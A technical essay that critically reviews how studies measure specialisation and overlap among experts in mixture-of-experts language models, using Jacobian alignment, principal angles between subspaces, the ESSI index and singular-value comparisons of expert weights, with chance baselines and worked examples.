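Liu studies the matrices $J_e$ in the first sum and leaves out the second sum to isolate the experts. But the second sum can dominate. Suppose a layer with a single input $x$ has two experts with constant outputs of 4 and −4, and a soft router gives them scores of $x$ and $−x$. Both experts have a Jacobian of zero, but the layer computes $4\tanh x$, which has a slope of 4 at $x = 0$.

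### Reported alignments and their chance levels

For unrelated $d \times d$ Jacobians, the $1/\sqrt{D}$ rule gives a standard deviation of $1/d$. The next table compares this with the values Liu reports. The WikiText row assumes that its hidden states had 64 entries, as in the synthetic model, and the Mixtral rows give one value for each of two text collections.

| Model and layer | Alignment (mean ± standard deviation over pairs) | Chance scatter, full Jacobian |
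|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | between −0.01 and 0.015 | 0.016 |
| WikiText, top-2 routing | −0.04 ± 0.24 | 0.016 |
| WikiText, soft routing | 0.07 ± 0.56 | 0.016 |
| Mixtral, layer 3 | 0.085 ± 0.020; 0.064 ± 0.016 | 0.00024 |
| Mixtral, layer 16 | 0.068 ± 0.016; 0.062 ± 0.020 | 0.00024 |
| Mixtral, layer 29 | 0.034 ± 0.017; 0.041 ± 0.021 | 0.00024 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, layers 3, 16 and 22 | 0.000 to 0.001, ± 0.023 to 0.024 | 0.0005 |

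All the synthetic values lie within one standard deviation of zero, so unrelated random matrices would give the same result. Untrained experts would too, because they start from independent random weights. The targets were also random, so the task had no meaningful structure to divide among the experts. This experiment therefore can't distinguish specialisation from the absence of any relation between the experts.

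How similarly two experts' weights change during training can depend more on their starting weights than on their intended domains. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) measured these changes in a biomedical and a legal expert. The cosine between the two sets of changes was 0.0003 when the experts started from random weights, but 0.37 when they started as copies of one network. A low cosine is therefore more informative for experts that started as copies. When the researchers restricted each copy's updates to its own domain, the cosine fell below 0.01 in both model families they tested.

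### Strong alignments behind a mean near zero

The mean alignments on WikiText are also near zero, but here it is because strong positive and negative alignments nearly cancel. The standard deviations are about 15 times chance with top-2 routing and 36 times chance with soft routing, so many pairs must be strongly aligned in one direction or the other. The mean could not have been strongly negative, because the cosines among eight vectors cannot average less than −1/7. Otherwise, the squared length of the sum of the normalised vectors would be negative.

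The participation ratio, which the previous section applied to hidden states, gives a better summary. Applied to the flattened average Jacobians of $E$ experts, scaled to length 1, it depends only on the mean square $m$ of the alignments:

$$\gamma=\frac{E}{1+(E-1)\,m}$$

The participation ratio is almost exactly 8 for eight unrelated Jacobians and 1 for eight copies. The mean square similarity, which is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, is 0.059 for top-2 routing and 0.32 for soft routing. If the reported figures cover the 28 pairs in one layer, the participation ratio is 5.7 with top-2 routing and 2.5 with soft routing. The eight soft-routed experts thus behave, on average, like two or three distinct linear maps and their negatives, even though their mean similarity is only 0.07.

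Two experts that give opposite outputs for the same input are not necessarily redundant. If one applies a linear map $A$ and the other applies $-A$, with router weights $g_1$ and $g_2$, the layer computes $(g_1-g_2)A$, so the router can scale or reverse the map by changing the weights.

In *Geometric Asymmetry*, Liu repeated the comparison in a three-layer transformer with 128-dimensional hidden states. Alignment stayed low with top-2 routing, while soft routing produced peaks of high alignment. Liu concludes that sparse routing separates the experts' functions and fully soft routing makes the experts collapse towards redundant mappings.

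The paper's descriptions of this experiment contradict each other. According to its methods section, the expert parameters stayed fixed while the routing changed, but according to its appendix, Liu trained each model independently. Separate training is more plausible. With fixed experts and a plain average, changing the router could not affect alignment in the first mixture-of-experts layer, because neither the experts nor their inputs would change. Soft routing could well make experts more alike during training, because each expert then learns from every token. But alignment may also vary between training runs with the same kind of routing, and measuring that variation would require repeated runs of each kind.

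### Whether Mixtral's experts share an ancestor

Mixtral's reported mean alignments are about 140 to 350 times the scatter expected by chance. That scatter is only 0.00024 because a full Jacobian in Mixtral has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or almost 17 million. If each expert's average Jacobian consists of a part common to all the experts and a part unrelated to the others, alignment equals the common part's share of the squared length, which would be 3% to 9% in Mixtral.

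Experts copied from one ordinary network could produce such a common part. Mixtral's developers have not disclosed how they initialised the experts, but *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* found cosines of about 0.6 between the weights of Mixtral's experts and the corresponding feed-forward network in the dense Mistral 7B, and mostly 0.2 to 0.4 between the experts themselves. If each expert is a mixture of one ancestor and independent changes, and has a cosine of 0.6 with the ancestor, two experts should have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is consistent with the range found between Mixtral's experts.

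The order of the neurons is stronger evidence. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change the function it computes, so there is no reason to expect similar neurons to be in the same positions in separately trained experts. The same study searched for the order that best matched one expert's neurons to another's. In Mixtral the best order was close to the existing one, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, which were trained from scratch, the correlation was practically zero.

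Experts known to have started as copies can drift about as far from the original as Mixtral's seem to have done. In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) copied the feed-forward networks of a 2-billion-parameter model to make experts, then continued training. With a small constant learning rate, the cosine similarity between the experts' weights and the original weights stayed close to 1. After they raised the learning rate again, it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, while the model's predictions improved.

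The similarity of two experts' weights gives a rough estimate of how similar their Jacobians should be. An expert's average Jacobian depends on a product of its input and output matrices. If the corresponding matrices of two experts have a cosine of $\rho$ and otherwise differ at random, their products have a cosine of about $\rho^2$. For Mixtral's typical $\rho$ of 0.3, this gives 0.09, and differences in which neurons are active would lower it further. The reported alignments of 0.034 to 0.085 are therefore about what common ancestry would produce. They are lowest in layer 29, and the experts' weights are also less similar in most of the deeper layers.

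Experts trained from scratch could also have Jacobians with a common part if they all learned to dampen or amplify a direction that the layer's hidden states share. Measuring alignment in DeepSeekMoE would help to separate this explanation from common ancestry, because a similar positive mean there would show that experts can be aligned without a common ancestor.

### The unexplained spread in Qwen1.5-MoE

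Qwen1.5-MoE's mean alignment is indistinguishable from zero, which is consistent with its origin in a dense model. Experts that Qwen made from different segments of that model contain different neurons, so they may not have resembled each other even at the start.

The spread of the alignments is harder to explain. With 2,048 entries in each hidden state, unrelated full Jacobians should have alignments within about 0.0005 of zero, but the reported standard deviation is roughly fifty times that.

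Shared directions could account for the difference. Suppose all the experts respond mainly to the same $a$ input directions and write mainly to the same $b$ output directions, but connect them at random. The scatter is then $1/\sqrt{ab}$ instead of $1/2048$, and a value of 0.024 requires $ab$ to be about 1,700, for example 42 directions on each side. This explanation is plausible because Qwen1.5-MoE's experts share some directions in their weights. If it is correct, many pairs of experts have a real relation, but the positive and negative relations cancel in the mean.

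The method of calculation could also be responsible. Liu does not state whether the analysis of the large models used full Jacobians or an approximation. A common shortcut in automatic differentiation is to differentiate the sum of an expert's outputs, which gives one vector per expert instead of a matrix. For such vectors, the standard deviation expected by chance would be 1/√2048, or 0.022, in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the reported values are 0.023 to 0.024. In Mixtral it would be 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the reported values are 0.016 to 0.021.

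This match in two models of different sizes suggests that Liu used the shortcut, but doesn't establish it. If the comparison did use one vector per expert, it would measure only how the sum of the outputs changes, and Qwen1.5-MoE's result would be almost entirely due to chance. Chance still wouldn't explain Mixtral's positive means, because the average over 28 unrelated pairs should lie within about 0.003 of zero.

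### Smaller Jacobians than in dense layers

Liu also compared the sizes of the Jacobians in the small models. In the synthetic experiment, the experts' average Jacobians had smaller leading singular values than those of a dense network the size of one expert, and the remaining singular values fell off faster. On WikiText, the models with experts again had smaller Jacobian norms. Liu interprets this as a flattening of the learned function and suggests that it might reduce hallucinations in large models, which these experiments do not test.

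Cancellation affects this comparison too. In the example above, expert C's Jacobian has a largest singular value of 10 at both hidden states, but the average of the two Jacobians has a largest singular value of 1. So a small value for the average Jacobian doesn't imply low sensitivity at any particular token. Averaging the singular values of the separate Jacobians would avoid the cancellation.

Unequal training is another possible cause. On the synthetic data, the dense network had to memorise every pair, while each expert with top-2 routing received only a quarter of them on average. With fewer pairs to fit, an expert may change less during training and keep a smaller Jacobian. A fair comparison would match the models' training errors and report the singular values before training as a baseline.

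Averaging over experts can shrink a whole layer's Jacobian even if every expert is as sensitive as a dense network. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) proves that averaging $k$ experts with equal weights and independent Jacobians divides the Jacobian's variance by $k$. With two experts, the typical size of the entries falls to 71% of the dense value. The paper treats this as a limiting intuition, since trained experts are neither independent nor equally weighted. The effect could contribute to the WikiText result if those norms describe complete layers, but it can't explain smaller Jacobians in individual experts.

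### What a value near zero rules out

If two experts process the same inputs and the alignment between their plain average Jacobians is near zero, their average linear maps are not copies or rescalings of each other. This rules out the simplest kind of redundancy, in which every expert has learned the same function at a different scale. The soft-routed experts on WikiText come much closer to this kind of redundancy.

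But experts with independent random weights can pass this test without having learned anything. Experts can also pass it while responding almost identically to every token, as C and D do. Liu suggests that Jacobian alignment could be a more reliable guide than overlapping inputs for deciding which experts to merge or prune, but leaves this for future work to test. Used alone, Jacobian alignment would wrongly count C and D as distinct experts and A and B as duplicates.

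One alternative is to compare the experts' outputs. Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Meta Expert* that ordinary cosines between experts "collapse toward zero" in high dimensions. They instead feed the same tokens to every expert, compute the covariance matrix of each expert's outputs, and take the cosine between the flattened matrices, so fixed offsets and changes of sign no longer affect the result.

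However, a covariance matrix records which output directions an expert uses, not which tokens make it use them. Two experts that write along the same directions in response to entirely different tokens can therefore score 1. Unrelated experts also score above zero on average. If their outputs have a participation ratio of $\gamma$ in $H$ dimensions, the expected score is $\gamma/H$, or 0.25 for a ratio of 256 in 1,024 dimensions.

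Comparing Jacobians at each token, before any averaging over tokens, would preserve this information. It doesn't require computing the full matrices. If $z$ is a random nudge with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(J_e z)\cdot(J_{e'}z)\big]=\mathrm{vec}(J_e)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(J_{e'})$$

Researchers could therefore nudge a hidden state in many random directions, record how each expert's output changes, and estimate the cosine at that token. This would give −0.6 for A and B at both hidden states, and 0.99 for C and D. To get a chance level for a pair, researchers could shuffle the entries of one expert's output in a fixed random order and repeat the calculation.

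## How far apart the experts' input subspaces lie

Effective rank counts the directions along which an expert's inputs mostly vary, but it doesn't identify them. Two experts of effective rank five could share all five directions or none, so Liu also compared the directions in Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE. The input subspaces partly overlapped, even though the experts' Jacobians were almost unrelated.

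### From principal angles to a distance

A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions, such as a plane through the origin. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two five-dimensional subspaces have five principal angles. They share a direction if any of these angles is 0°, and they are completely perpendicular if all five are 90°.

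To calculate the angles, put perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of two matrices, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The singular values of $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The Grassmann distance combines the angles, measured in radians:

$$d_G=\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2+\dots+\theta_n^2}$$

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a case small enough to work out by hand. One plane contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, √3/2). The dot products between the two pairs form the matrix

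$$Q_1^{\top}Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 1 and 1/2, so the angles are 0° and 60°. The planes share one direction and are tilted 60° apart in the other, and their Grassmann distance is π/3, or about 1.05.

### Making Liu's scale readable

Liu took the first five principal components of each expert's inputs and calculated the distance between every pair of experts. The largest possible distance is $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt5$, or 3.51. Because the formula squares the angles, the distance falls slowly at first as two subspaces begin to share directions. The next table assumes that the directions they don't share are perpendicular.

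| Directions shared, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassmann distance | 3.51 | 3.14 | 2.72 | 2.22 | 1.57 | 0 |

Random low-dimensional subspaces of a large space are almost as far apart as possible. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average principal angle of 88.7° between random subspaces with only a few dimensions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. For random five-dimensional subspaces, the expected distance is about 3.45 in Mixtral's 4,096 dimensions and 3.42 in Qwen1.5-MoE's 2,048. Liu's averages are all well below these values.

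| Model and layer | Distance, first text collection | Distance, second text collection | Shared directions that would give this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, layer 3 | 2.06 ± 0.30 | 2.13 ± 0.23 | 3.2 to 3.3 |
| Mixtral, layer 16 | 2.54 ± 0.32 | 2.51 ± 0.31 | 2.4 |
| Mixtral, layer 29 | 2.48 ± 0.31 | 2.55 ± 0.28 | 2.4 to 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, layer 3 | 2.50 ± 0.28 | 2.44 ± 0.26 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
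| Qwen1.5-MoE, layer 16 | 2.42 ± 0.35 | 2.38 ± 0.38 | 2.6 to 2.7 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, layer 22 | 2.69 ± 0.26 | 2.60 ± 0.54 | 2.1 to 2.3 |

The last column is $5-(2d_G/\pi)^2$. A distance of 2.5 is 71% of the maximum but corresponds to sharing about half of the directions. Liu nevertheless describes distances like these as large, "indicating substantial separation", and infers some overlap because they are below the maximum.

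The experts need not share any direction exactly, since five angles of 64° also give a distance of 2.5. The average squared cosine of the angles describes the overlap more directly. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones, and at a distance of 2.5 it must lie between 0.19 and 0.43. For random subspaces, the expected value is the dimension of each subspace divided by that of the whole space, as the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes in a check for redundant experts. In Mixtral this is 5/4096, or about 0.001, so the overlap is far above chance. Liu would have to publish the individual angles to show how much of it comes from directions that experts share exactly.

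Some of the overlap between experts may come from the calculation, because the zero-padding described earlier can put the mean of an expert's inputs among its five directions. If all the experts have similar means, this alone gives them a direction in common.

### Differences that sampling creates

Other errors make experts look further apart than they are. Even if two experts received random samples of the same tokens, their principal components would differ somewhat. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a bound on the error in a subspace estimated from a sample. For the first $n$ principal components it is

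$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sin^2\theta_i}\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|\hat C-C\|}{\lambda_n-\lambda_{n+1}}$$

Here $C$ is the true covariance, $\hat C$ is the sample covariance, and the angles are between the true and estimated subspaces. The denominator is the variance of the last component kept minus that of the first one dropped. If the fifth and sixth components have variances of 1.00 and 0.99, a small sampling error can swap them. Two samples could then agree on four directions but have perpendicular fifth directions, which gives a distance of 1.57 between experts with identical inputs.

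This problem is probably worse in Qwen1.5-MoE than in Mixtral, because each of its experts receives far fewer tokens. Splitting one expert's tokens into random halves and measuring the distance between the two halves' subspaces would show how large the effect is. Liu reports the spread across pairs of experts but no such baseline. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), which compares subspaces for different behaviours of language models, includes several of the missing checks: it resamples the data, compares the results with random subspaces, and varies the number of dimensions. The amount of overlap changed with the number of dimensions, but the order of the relationships between categories stayed stable.

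### Sparse and soft routing in a small model

In the small transformer with eight experts, the average distance was 2.46 with top-2 routing and 0.48 with fully soft routing. Its hidden states have only 128 entries, so random subspaces would be about 3.15 apart, closer than in the large models. The top-2 distance is again equivalent to sharing about half of the directions. With soft routing, the subspaces nearly coincide. If the five angles between two subspaces were equal, each would be only 12°.

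Liu concludes that sparse routing separates the experts' subspaces and soft routing collapses them. Part of this difference comes from how the distance is measured. Under soft routing, each expert's data include every token, multiplied by that expert's weight. If the router gave all eight experts a weight of 1/8 on every token, the distance would be zero, whatever the experts had learned. Top-2 routing gives the experts different sets of tokens, so some distance would appear even if the sets were random. A run with random top-2 assignment would show how much of the 2.46 depends on what the router learned.

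Liu also writes that a distance near zero indicates "redundant functional roles". The subspaces describe hidden states before any expert has processed them, so they can't establish this.

### Variation inside each expert's region as a baseline

Tian and colleagues argue that the distance between experts needs a natural unit, and they take it from the variation within each expert's own inputs. They measure distance with a normalised chordal distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

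$$d_{\text{ch}}(U,V)=\sqrt{\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sin^2\theta_i}$$

The two planes above have a chordal distance of √(0.75/2), or 0.61. One minus the squared distance is the average squared cosine, which measures the overlap. The subspaces here have $p=128$ dimensions instead of Liu's five.

The calculation has three steps. First, each expert $e$ gets a global subspace $G_e$, made of the first 128 principal components of all its inputs, weighted by the router. Next, the researchers pick several hundred or a few thousand of the expert's tokens as anchors. For each anchor $a$ they find the 256 nearest hidden states in a sample of the expert's tokens, and calculate a local subspace $L_{e,a}$ from those neighbours alone. Finally, they divide the average distance between experts by the average distance between an expert's global subspace and its local ones:

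$$\text{ESSI}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{e<f}\;d_{\text{ch}}(G_e,G_f)}{\sum_e\lambda_e\,\operatorname{mean}_{a}\;d_{\text{ch}}(G_e,L_{e,a})}$$

ESSI stands for Expert Subspace Separation Index, and $\lambda_e$ is the expert's share of the load. In layer 4 of OLMoE, experts lie 0.838 apart on average and the internal distance is 0.876, so the ESSI is 0.957. Tian and colleagues interpret values well above 1 as strong separation. They take values near 1 to suggest that experts differ from one another about as much as neighbourhoods within one expert differ from the whole.

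They measured three layers in each of six models, using a mixture of web text, Python code, scientific articles and dialogue. The index ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. The last column of the next table shows the index each model would have if its experts were completely perpendicular, given its measured internal distances.

| Model | Distance between experts | Distance within experts | ESSI | ESSI if experts were perpendicular |
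|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.81–0.84 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.94–0.98 | 1.14–1.20 |
| Mixtral | 0.68–0.73 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.78–0.86 | 1.12–1.17 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 0.78–0.80 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.95–1.01 | 1.21–1.27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.84 | 1.02–1.03 | 1.19–1.25 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.64–0.82 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.86–1.02 | 1.25–1.40 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.83–0.88 | 0.79–0.83 | 1.05–1.06 | 1.21–1.27 |

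Tian and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a hard partition of directions, because such a partition would put the index well above 1. But the chordal distance can't exceed 1 and the internal distances are already large, so even perpendicular experts would score only 1.12 to 1.40.

Sampling error probably accounts for part of the internal distance, because the researchers estimate 128 local directions from only 256 hidden states. Suppose an expert's inputs vary equally along 512 directions everywhere in its region. The 128 strongest directions in any sample would then be close to a random choice from the 512. A local and a global subspace would overlap by about a quarter and lie 0.87 apart, even though the neighbourhoods don't differ. Two experts that received random samples of these same tokens would also lie 0.87 apart, giving an index of 1. Real hidden states vary more along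 some directions than others, so global subspaces based on thousands of tokens should be more stable than in this example, but local subspaces are based on far less data.

Some of the internal variation is probably real, because an expert's inputs are diverse. Lasy and colleagues grouped the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection by meaning. They found an average of 10.8 groups per expert in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, only slightly fewer than with random grouping. If one expert receives brackets, surnames and chemical terms, the directions in which inputs vary near one kind of token may differ a lot from those for the whole set.

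The unscaled distances are better evidence of overlap. In OLMoE, they imply that two experts typically share 30% to 34% of their 128-dimensional subspaces, compared with 6% for random subspaces. In Mixtral, the overlap is 46% to 53%, compared with 3% for random subspaces. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because experts receive some of the same tokens. On average, a Mixtral expert shares a seventh of its tokens with each of the others.

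Tian and colleagues also compared each expert's subspace with the strongest directions among all the tokens entering the layer. In OLMoE, the 128 strongest directions contained half of a typical expert's subspace, and the 512 strongest contained 85%. For Mixtral, the figures were 70% and 98%. The experts' subspaces therefore lie mostly within the same strong directions. The router can still separate their tokens, because it can use weaker directions. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that load balancing pushes the router to ignore the component that all hidden states share.

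These results leave out experts that received fewer than 2,048 tokens. In Qwen3.6, this excluded about half of the 256 experts in each layer. Experts that specialise in material uncommon in the test texts would be among them.

### Whether the chosen experts fit the token

Overlapping experts may still not be interchangeable. To test this, Tian and colleagues measured how well the subspaces of a token's chosen experts could reconstruct its hidden state, compared with those of other experts. For a set of experts $S$ and a hidden state $z$, the share left unexplained is

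$$r_S(z)=\frac{\|(I-P_S)(z-\mu_S)\|^2}{\|z-\mu_S\|^2}$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the weighted average of the experts' mean inputs, and $P_S$ is the projection onto the combined span of their subspaces. If $z-\mu_S$ is (3, 4) and the subspaces span only the first axis, they leave 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length unexplained.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the chosen experts with the same number of other experts with similar loads. Matching the loads matters because busy experts might otherwise fit better simply by receiving a wider range of tokens. In all 18 layers, the alternatives left a larger residual than the chosen experts, by a factor of 1.012 to 1.901, with a median of 1.283.

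| Model and layer | Unexplained by chosen experts | Unexplained by alternatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE, layer 7 | 10.2% | 19.3% | 1.90 |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | 26.0% | 37.1% | 1.43 |
| Mixtral, layer 8 | 73.6% | 79.6% | 1.08 |
| Gemma4, layer 15 | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.01 |

The difference is negligible in Gemma4's layer 15. The ratios are hard to compare across models, because Mixtral's two chosen experts cover at most 256 of 4,096 directions, while OLMoE's eight can cover 1,024 of 2,048. The normalisation can also hide a difference. If the alternative experts leave twice as much squared length unexplained, but their mean is also twice as far from the token in squared distance, the ratio is 1.

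The consistent direction is good evidence of input-region specialisation, since assigning tokens to experts at random should give ratios close to 1. It doesn't show that the specialisation was learned, because a linear router with random weights also tends to send similar hidden states to the same experts and would probably pass the test too.

### Two readings of partial overlap

Liu describes the subspaces as distinct but overlapping, while Tian and colleagues call them overlapping but say that the router's choices are coherent. These descriptions are compatible, and Liu and Tian and colleagues all reject the idea that experts divide the hidden states into separate sets of directions. They differ mainly in what they compare the distances with. Liu uses the distances for identical and perpendicular subspaces, while Tian and colleagues use the variation inside each expert. The matched-route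 test makes Tian and colleagues' description more informative, because it shows that the remaining differences between experts are related to which tokens they receive.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) studied the experts' outputs, which seem to be arranged similarly. It found that experts group into broad domains and, within each domain, cover largely distinct subfields with some local overlap.

The number of dimensions affects how much overlap a study finds. Near the middle of Mixtral, Liu's distances imply an average squared cosine of at most 0.43 for five dimensions, while Tian and colleagues' imply about 0.53 for 128. Chance alone would raise the value by only 0.03 between five and 128 dimensions. A plausible reason for the difference is that experts share many strong directions but order them differently, so a direction that comes third for one expert and ninth for another counts as shared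 only in the larger subspaces. The studies also use different texts and methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

The two studies also treat the mean differently. Tian and colleagues subtract each expert's own mean before finding its principal components, and say that their index doesn't cover differences in means. The zero-padding in Liu's calculation leaves part of the mean in, so two experts whose inputs differ only in their means can still lie some distance apart. The remaining mean can also make experts look more alike, because a large component common to all hidden states adds the same direction to every expert's subspace.

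The choice of distance can change which of two pairs of experts is farther apart. In *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, Ye and Lim (2014) list eight common distances and note that any distance unaffected by rotating the whole space must depend only on the principal angles. But the distances weight those angles differently. For example, if one pair of experts has angles of 0°, 0°, 0°, 90° and 90°, and another has five angles of 55°, the Grassmann distance is larger for the first pair (2.22 against 2.15), while the chordal distance is larger for the second (0.82 against 0.63).

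Both distances also give every direction in a subspace equal weight, even if the first holds 30% of the variance and the last only 1%. Researchers could instead calculate how much of the variance in one expert's inputs lies in another expert's subspace. Repeating the measurement with shuffled tokens and with a random linear router would show how much of the separation comes from training.

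## Overlap in experts' weights and in their outputs

Two experts can receive overlapping inputs and still process them differently. An expert's weights determine which directions of the hidden state it responds to and which directions it writes to, so some researchers compare experts' weights. Others run several experts on the same tokens and compare their outputs. The same pair of experts can look similar by one method and different by the other.

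### The strongest directions in the weights

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_m \sigma_m\,u_m v_m^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the input's component along the direction $v_m$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_m$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_m$. In *SD-MoE*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They compared the input directions $v_m$ for the two matrices that receive the hidden state, and the output directions $u_m$ for the matrix that produces the expert's output.

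They sorted the directions by singular value, cut the list into slices of 1%, and compared each slice of one expert with the same slice of another:

$$\text{sim}(i,j)=\sigma_{\max}\big(B_i^{\top}B_j\big)$$

The columns of $B_i$ are the directions in expert $i$'s slice, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. As Bykhovskaya and Gorin explain in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), $\sigma_{\max}$ is the cosine of the first principal angle, so it measures only how closely the best-matched pair of directions aligns.

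In the DeepSeek model, the top slice had a similarity of about 0.8 and held more than 30% of the weights' energy (the sum of the squared singular values). Similarity in the other slices averaged about 0.1. Across pairs of experts in the two models, similarity in the top slice averaged about 0.7 and sometimes exceeded 0.9. The routed experts overlap even though both models have shared experts, which should absorb common knowledge.

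Because the measure is based on the best match, it is well above zero even for unrelated experts. If each slice contains $k$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, $B_i^{\top}B_j$ is a $k\times k$ matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. The largest singular value of such a matrix is about $2\sqrt k$ times that standard deviation, so the chance level is roughly $2\sqrt{k/d}$. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) describes the exact distribution. With $k=20$ and $d=2{,}048$, the chance level is about 0.20, nine times the typical cosine between two random vectors.

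Similarities of 0.7 to 0.9 are far above this level, but 0.1 is below it. This may be because the published figures are averages over all the cosines in a slice, which would be about 0.08 for random subspaces. Under the printed formula, two experts would score 1 if they shared a single direction exactly, even if their other 19 directions were perpendicular, whereas an average of 0.8 would require them to share most of the slice.

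The low values outside the top slice don't rule out shared directions there. A direction that ranks 30th in one expert and 50th in another falls into different slices, so it doesn't count as shared.

### Why experts would learn the same directions

Qwen made the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE from segments of one dense network, so they might have inherited common directions. But Huang and colleagues found the same overlap in Qwen-style models that they trained from scratch. They trace it to the gradient. For a matrix inside expert $i$, the gradient is a sum over the tokens $t$ that the expert receives:

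$$G^{(i)}=\sum_{t}\delta_t x_t^{\top}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input and $\delta_t$ is the error signal at the matrix's output. If every input has a large component in the same small subspace, every expert's gradient contains a large term from that subspace, whichever tokens the router sends to that expert.

Suppose the first entry of every hidden state is 10. Expert A receives (10, 1) with error (1, 0), and expert B receives (10, −1) with error (0, 1). Their gradients are

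$$G_A=\begin{pmatrix}10&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\10&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The input directions of these gradients have a cosine of 0.98, so both experts mainly learn to respond to the first entry.

Measurements in Qwen1.5-MoE support this account. The strongest 1% of directions in the hidden states were very similar across random text sequences. The strongest gradient directions were also very similar across experts, but the weaker ones were much less alike.

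However, the shared term remains only if the errors don't cancel. If one expert receives both tokens, with errors of 1 and −1 in a single output, its gradient is (10, 1) − (10, −1) = (0, 2), and the large shared entry disappears. Huang and colleagues' derivation therefore requires the shared part to dominate the sum of the gradients as well as the inputs. The similarity they measured between experts' gradients suggests that the shared part did not cancel completely.

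Huang and colleagues also used web text to test what the shared directions encode in Qwen1.5-MoE. Nearly all tokens had a large component along the leading directions, but for most other directions only a few tokens did. Shuffling the tokens changed the components along the top 1% of directions more than those along the rest. They conclude that the shared directions mainly encode syntax.

The shuffling test shows sensitivity to word order, but word order affects more than syntax. Shuffling also destroys the meaning of phrases and the link between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. The other 99% of directions may have changed less because they encode each token's identity, which shuffling preserves. Comparing shuffled text with grammatical nonsense, such as sentences with random nouns and verbs, would separate syntax from meaning.

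Huang and colleagues found that the router's vectors align with the same leading directions, and concluded that this prevents the router from specialising. But as with the auxiliary loss, a component that all the router's vectors share cancels out, so the alignment can affect routing only if it differs between experts.

### Shared input directions with unrelated Jacobians

Liu found an average Jacobian alignment of practically zero in the same Qwen1.5-MoE. This seems to contradict the overlap in its weights, but the measures compare different things. Take two experts that each consist of a single piece:

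$$W_1=u_1v^{\top},\qquad W_2=u_2v^{\top},\qquad u_1\cdot u_2=0$$

Both respond to the same input direction $v$, so their input similarity is 1. The dot product of the flattened matrices is

$$\mathrm{tr}(W_1^{\top}W_2)=(u_1\cdot u_2)(v\cdot v)=0$$

For example, let $v$ be (1, 0), $u_1$ be (1, 0) and $u_2$ be (0, 1). For the input (3, 5), the first expert returns (3, 0) and the second returns (0, 3). Both outputs depend only on the first coordinate of the input, but they point in perpendicular directions. Since these experts are linear, their weight matrices are also their Jacobians, so their Jacobian alignment is 0. The gradients $G_A$ and $G_B$ above have the same structure, so common inputs can align the input directions that experts respond to without aligning their outputs.

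Experts can share both their input and output directions and still have unrelated Jacobians. If one expert returns its two inputs unchanged and another swaps them, both have the same input and output planes. But their flattened Jacobians, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), have a cosine of 0. Jacobian alignment depends on how each expert maps inputs to outputs, which a comparison of subspaces does not measure.

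The top slice also contains only part of the weights' energy. If two matrices had identical top slices holding 30% of their energy but were otherwise unrelated, the cosine similarity between the flattened matrices would be about 0.3. Cancellation between tokens could further lower the alignment of the average Jacobians. Both results for Qwen1.5-MoE can therefore be correct, although how Liu calculated the Jacobians remains uncertain.

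### Training with a separate common part

Huang and colleagues then changed the training so that experts no longer have to learn the shared directions separately. In their method, SD-MoE, each expert's matrix is a sum:

$$W^{(i)}=W_c+W_u^{(i)}$$

All the experts share the common matrix $W_c$, which has eight directions. Each expert $i$ also has its own matrix $W_u^{(i)}$, which starts out perpendicular to $W_c$. During training, the part of each gradient that involves the common input or output directions updates $W_c$, and the rest updates $W_u^{(i)}$. The method recalculates the common directions every 16 steps.

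They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with and without this change, and tested them on eight reasoning and language tasks.

| Model type | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average score without SD-MoE | Average score with SD-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 billion | 0.8 billion | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 2 billion | 0.8 billion | 50.5% | 54.0% |
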